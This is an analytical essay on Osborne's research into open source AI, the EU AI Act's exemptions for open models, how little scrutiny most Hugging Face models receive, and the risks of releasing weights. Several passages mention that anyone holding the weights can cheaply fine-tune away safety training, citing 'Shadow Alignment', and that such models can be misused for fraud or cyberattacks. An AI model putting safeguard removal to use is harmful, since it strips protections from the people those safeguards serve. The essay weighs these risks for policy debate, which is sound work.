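For the start-up's 7-billion-weight model, a third of the original training compute is 1.4 × 10^23 operations. Someone who fine-tuned all of its weights on 2 billion tokens would use about 8.4 × 10^19 operations, or 0.02% of the original compute. They would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach a third. If they didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. For a model with systemic risk, it would be a third of 10^25.

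Even a fine-tuner who crossed the compute threshold would only have to document their own changes and the data they added, unless the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove its safety training.

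### Are there open source models with systemic risk?

In August 2025, Osborne and colleagues wrote that there were "currently no open-source GPAISR models", meaning open source models with systemic risk. This was already debatable, because Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), by three of the same authors, had reported that eight models had probably crossed the 10^25 threshold by August 2024. Anyone could download the weights of two of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B.

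The authors would not count Llama as open source because of its licence. Nemotron is a harder case because NVIDIA's licence allowed commercial use, modification and redistribution. The claim may have been defensible on a strict reading of that licence, but not every model above the threshold had secret weights.

The claim is probably out of date by December 2026. Osborne cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 25 models had crossed the threshold by February 2025, about three times as many as six months earlier. As training runs grow, developers of leading open models find it harder to stay below a fixed limit, and they may lose the exemption however permissive their licences are.

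### Osborne's own judgements

Osborne gives his own opinions mostly in the April guide. He welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". That is fair, since even a GPAI model that fully qualifies for the exemptions still needs a copyright policy and a data summary.

He also said developers urgently needed to find out whether the rules applied to them. He wanted research into how much they knew, guidance on compliance and suitable licences, and more investment in open source tools for testing models. The August guide provided some of the guidance he wanted.

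The urgency was real for companies that train large models, but less so for most other open source developers. Many are researchers, hobbyists or people who fine-tune models, and the GPAI rules mostly do not apply to them. In the more reassuring August guide, Osborne and colleagues stress that much research falls outside the Act. They add that sharing a model without making money from it may not count as commercial activity, though they call that an open question.

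The duties for GPAI models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In his report on the GOSIM forum in Paris, Osborne also records a panel's call for "enthusiastic compliance" with the Act, but he does not adopt that view himself. In his guides, he more modestly encourages developers to prepare.

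Osborne's clearest opinion on policy is about the Code of Practice. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* says that parts of the first draft would have made it impossible for open source projects to comply. One disputed requirement was an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. The third draft, in March 2025, let developers answer that they had none. Osborne called this "a positive development" and credited open source advocates.

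He does not explain why in the guide, but open source licences let people use a model for any purpose, so a developer required to list forbidden uses might have to give up an open licence. However, the requirement was in a documentation form that exempt providers did not have to fill in, so it mattered mainly to developers of open models with systemic risk and to anyone who followed the Code voluntarily.

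The final Code, published in July 2025, kept some of this flexibility. Developers who follow it must warn users not to infringe copyright, but Osborne and colleagues note that developers of open models can put the warning in the documentation instead of an acceptable use policy. This informs users of the law without adding a restriction to the licence.

### Does the exemption reward open-washing?

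Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse argue in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), a paper Osborne recommends, that the Act could encourage open-washing. They compared more than 45 AI systems on 14 aspects of openness and found that many so-called open source models offered little beyond their weights, and that developers often withheld information about training data. If a licence is enough to earn an exemption, a company can publish its weights, keep the rest secret and still avoid some regulation.

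The Commission's guidelines give this argument some support. The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release is already transparent, but the release can leave out most of what the exempted documents would contain. A developer can publish weights, an architecture and instructions without revealing how it trained or tested the model or how much energy it used, and still be exempt from documenting those matters for the AI Office.

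However, the guidelines, published after the paper, make the exemption harder to abuse. They exclude Llama-style licences and models that developers monetise, and they still require the data summary. Developers also gain fairly little from the exemption, which spares them from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. It might even lead some companies to drop restrictions from their licences, which would benefit users. But it gives them no reason to publish their training code, so the objection still holds for the parts of a release that matter most to researchers.

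A release can therefore pass the Act's test and fail the OSAID. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, architecture and user instructions under the permissive MIT licence, along with a copyright policy and the required data summary, but keeps its training and data-processing code secret. The model qualifies for the exemption if it is below the systemic risk threshold and the company does not monetise it. But it fails the OSAID because the code is missing and the data summary is not detailed enough.

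A developer could also publish everything the OSAID requires and still get no exemption under the Act if it charged for the model or trained it with more than 10^25 operations.

In 2024, one reason Osborne gave for wanting a clear definition of open source AI was that regulators needed one to apply the exemptions properly. That reason is weaker now that the Commission has written its own test, which a developer can pass without meeting the OSAID. In the guides, Osborne explains the test but does not say whether it should be stricter.

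## How does Osborne weigh the benefits of openness against the risk of misuse?

The AI Act excludes the most capable models from its open source exemptions because of the risks they pose. Osborne has written much less about those risks than about the benefits of openness, though he has doubts about some of those benefits.

### The case for openness

When the Open Source Initiative asked Osborne why AI should be open source, he said openness gives people access to state-of-the-art AI and makes research reproducible. He added that it exposes AI to scrutiny and lets more people take part in designing, developing and governing it.

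The argument from access is mostly about cost, since many organisations that cannot afford to train a large model can afford to adapt one. In the thesis, Osborne gives the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600 by training Meta's Llama further. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

To show that openness helps reproducibility, Osborne points to the history of AI software. In 2007, sixteen researchers complained that hardly anyone in machine learning shared their code, whereas AI research is now "practically unthinkable" without open source software. This history is good evidence for sharing software, but it supports releasing the weights of powerful models only by analogy.

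His main example of participation is BigScience, the volunteer project that built BLOOM. He admitted in the interview that there were still only a handful of such projects. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* notes that most developers of open language models release a model only after finishing it. Outsiders therefore usually have little say in how a model is made.

Of the benefits of openness, scrutiny bears most directly on safety. Open source developers often cite Linus' Law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which means that if enough people can read a program, someone will notice each fault. Meta made a version of this argument for Llama 2, saying that the "wisdom of the crowds" would make the model safer.

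Osborne thinks open models do not yet meet the conditions for effective outside scrutiny. Nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights, so outsiders have to test how the model behaves, and they may miss failures they did not think to test for. With the training data and code, they would know where to look, but developers rarely publish them. He told the Open Source Initiative that improving the "auditability and therefore the safety" of open models was urgent.

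His remedies are fuller releases, better open source testing tools, and public money for community projects. According to Osborne's report, panellists at the Paris forum also wanted more open evaluation tools like Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. One argued that openness lets people worldwide check models for biases and vulnerabilities.

### How many people look at an open model?

Osborne's research partly tests the scrutiny argument. For *The AI Community Building the Future* (2024), Osborne, Ding and Kirk collected public records from Hugging Face Hub in October 2023, covering 348,181 models, 65,761 datasets and 156,642 demonstration apps. They counted likes, downloads, discussions and commits (saved changes to a project's files). They also mapped which developers had worked on the same models and which models the apps used.

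About 71% of the models had no downloads, while 1% of them accounted for 99% of all downloads. About 84% of the models had no discussions. Of the roughly 100,000 developers who had contributed to a model, 89% had never contributed to one that anyone else had worked on. BLOOM had more contributors than any other model on the site, but still only 18.

The download counts covered only the previous 30 days, so some models with no recorded downloads may have been downloaded earlier. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge this limit but also write that most models "have not been downloaded once", which the data cannot show.

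The study is still strong evidence that publishing a model does not automatically attract reviewers. About 247,000 models had apparently gone a month without a download. But a model that nobody uses is unlikely to harm anyone by accident, so it matters more whether people inspect the popular ones. At the time, 86 models had more than a million downloads each.

The study does not measure whether people inspect models for flaws. A researcher who downloads a model, finds a serious flaw and publishes a paper about it adds one download and no commits, while a million people could download a model without any of them looking for flaws. The 89% figure describes how developers work together on the site, not the share of models that nobody has checked.

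Other research gives some reason to think that, even with popular models, most of the people paying attention are not looking for faults. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* cites findings that people on the site gather around a new model and soon move on to the next. They tend to ask for documentation, support or wider access rather than help improve the model. Those who do make changes mostly try to raise its performance, whereas maintainers of ordinary software spend more of their time fixing bugs.

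Faults are also harder to fix in a model than in a program. A programmer can often fix a bug by correcting a few lines of code and sending the correction to the project, but fixing a model usually requires further training, and everyone who has the old weights then has to switch to the new ones. The scrutiny argument is therefore plausible for a small number of well-known models, especially those with published data and code, but weak as a general argument for releasing weights.

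Osborne and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that few enough models are widely used for policymakers to govern them. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect ordinary users, but it is less reassuring about deliberate misuse. A criminal needs only one copy, and a model modified for fraud could do a lot of damage with fifty downloads.

### Who gains from openness

Osborne also doubts that openness takes much power away from large technology companies. Companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they give software away, and Osborne (2024) investigated their reasons in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*. He studied 43 AI software projects that companies and other organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. He read the projects' proposals and announcements, collected questionnaire answers from the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed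 ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

All 16 respondents said attracting new contributors was an important reason for the donation. Most also wanted neutral governance (81%) and the credibility of the foundation's name (75%). One maintainer said his company would continue the same work but hoped outsiders would help it reach its own goals. Some developers also wanted to give something back, and 38% of respondents said developers rather than managers had driven the decision.

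The study is limited to donations to the Linux Foundation, and Osborne discloses that he was working for the foundation as a research contractor. Nobody from PyTorch, Meta's widely used AI framework and probably the most important of the donations, answered the questionnaire. The study also covers software rather than models. Osborne argues in the thesis that many of the same incentives probably apply to model releases, but leaves this for other researchers to test.

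Meta's public statements support him. Mark Zuckerberg said that the company was releasing Llama because the model would improve as more people built on it, not because the company was "altruistic". Llama is no less useful to the people who download it as a result, but their access to future models depends on whether releasing them continues to suit Meta.

Open models also don't change who controls chips and cloud computing. Osborne reports that Nvidia had 70–90% of the market for AI chips, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud services that most developers rent. AI start-ups were paying much of the money they raised to those three cloud companies. Someone who downloads free weights still needs chips to run them, so open models may bring these companies more business. He concludes that open source AI has helped a few powerful companies entrench their influence.

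He therefore wants governments to invest at every layer, including computing power, not just in software. France let BigScience use a public supercomputer, and Singapore's national AI programme has built open models for South East Asian languages. But he also calls competing with the largest companies on their own terms "costly and perhaps futile". He is more attracted to smaller models that run on ordinary hardware, and asks whether building ever-larger models is justifiable, even if they are open source.

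If these doubts are right, a large shift in power cannot be counted among the benefits that offset the risks of releasing weights. This does not mean that withholding weights would distribute power better, because only the developer would then control the model. Osborne's research suggests that open release prevents some further concentration of power but does little to reverse the concentration that already exists.

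### What Osborne says about misuse

Osborne mostly reports other people's views on misuse. In the thesis, he writes that people have framed the release of models as a balance between helping research and preventing harm. He describes how OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, from the smallest, with 124 million weights, to the largest, with 1.5 billion, so that it could watch for misuse. Osborne calls this approach "avant-garde" for its time and contrasts it favourably with Google's dismissal of two researchers over a paper about the dangers of large language models.

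A staged release gives a developer time to learn before the final stage, but OpenAI could not take back the largest version after publishing it.

Osborne also warns that companies have used the debate for their own ends, presenting open source AI as good for innovation and democracy or as a threat to safety depending on what they sell. This is a good reason to be suspicious of both sides, but it does not show which side is right, because a company that profits from keeping its weights secret may still be correct that releasing them is dangerous.

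Osborne lists deepfakes, disinformation and malware among the risks. The one example he discusses in detail is Alpaca, whose creators took down its online demo after a week, partly because the model made things up. This is not a very good example of misuse, since the problem was an unreliable model rather than someone using it to do harm.

His joint work does not go much further. White and colleagues cite a review that found the benefits of open models outweigh the drawbacks, but they add that striking a balance "remains a critical challenge". Their Model Openness Framework does not cover safety. Osborne and colleagues come closest to a practical measure when they mention other researchers' proposals that Hugging Face should hire safety researchers and test unsafe models on its site. The forum report's chapter on responsible AI recommends openness as a way to improve security but does not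 discuss withholding weights.

Osborne does not name any capability that should lead a developer to withhold a model's weights, whether in the thesis's discussion of benefits and risks, in its conclusion, or in the interview. This is understandable, because he studies business motives and collaboration rather than security, but it leaves his case for openness without a stated limit. Nothing in that case suggests that a developer whose model is very good at designing computer viruses should keep the weights private.

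### The case for withholding weights

Suppose a company discovers, a month after launch, that its model can help people break into hospital networks. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can block the dangerous requests, ban the people who make them, or withdraw the model. If the company has released the weights, it can publish a safer version, but anyone who downloaded the original can keep using it.

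The company would also find it harder to discover the problem, because it cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Osborne includes both points, that a company cannot recall an open model and cannot monitor its use, in a list of five properties of open models that he takes from Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). According to the list, each property has both benefits and risks. For example, a hospital might choose an open model because nobody else can see its patients' data.

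Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. White and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *Shadow Alignment*, as an example of the scientific advances that open models make possible. Its subtitle refers to "the ease of subverting safely-aligned language models". The example is fair, since researchers need to know how fragile safeguards are, but the finding is also one of the better reasons to be careful about releasing weights.

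The same freedom to modify a model has good uses. Osborne reports that a speaker at the Paris forum said the search company Perplexity had removed political censorship from DeepSeek's models before offering them to customers. There is no obvious way to let people remove censorship from a model without also letting them remove its safeguards.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that the benefits of open source software, including security, do not fully carry over to AI. They call misuse a central risk of open foundation models but much less of a concern for traditional software. They cite non-consensual pornographic deepfakes as one harm that challenges support for unrestricted openness.

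The argument gets stronger as models improve. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon appear in an open one that nobody can monitor or recall. Any protections the closed model's developers added, however careful, will not protect anyone from the open model.

### How much does an open model add?

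The main reply to this argument is that critics should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and they can also misuse closed models. This reply is associated with Kapoor and colleagues. Osborne explains it in the thesis but does not use it to argue for releasing any particular model.

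The size of the marginal risk depends on what the open model is compared with. Suppose a gang can send 1,000 convincing fraudulent emails a day with older tools, 9,000 with a closed model whose provider keeps banning its accounts, and 10,000 with an open model. The open model adds 9,000 emails a day compared with older tools, but only 1,000 compared with the closed model. A supporter of openness will prefer the second comparison, which is the right one if the gang can get access to the closed model. But if the provider got better at catching criminals and cut the gang to 2,000 emails a day, the open model would add 8,000, even though it had not changed.

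In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restricting them in the future. Osborne ends his discussion of risk with that conclusion and does not add his own. Stopping there was reasonable in March 2025, although a lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual when nobody can monitor how people use the models.

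In 2025, Paris and colleagues reported that other researchers were calling for greater caution about publishing models with significant risks of misuse. These calls are a reason to assess such models carefully before release, but they do not show how much harm the models add, so they neither confirm nor refute the marginal-risk reply.

The marginal risk may also differ between kinds of harm. Better passwords and software updates can limit the damage from ordinary cyberattacks, but there may be no comparable defence if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A small marginal risk in computer crime does not mean the risk is small elsewhere, so a developer would have to assess each dangerous ability separately before releasing the weights.
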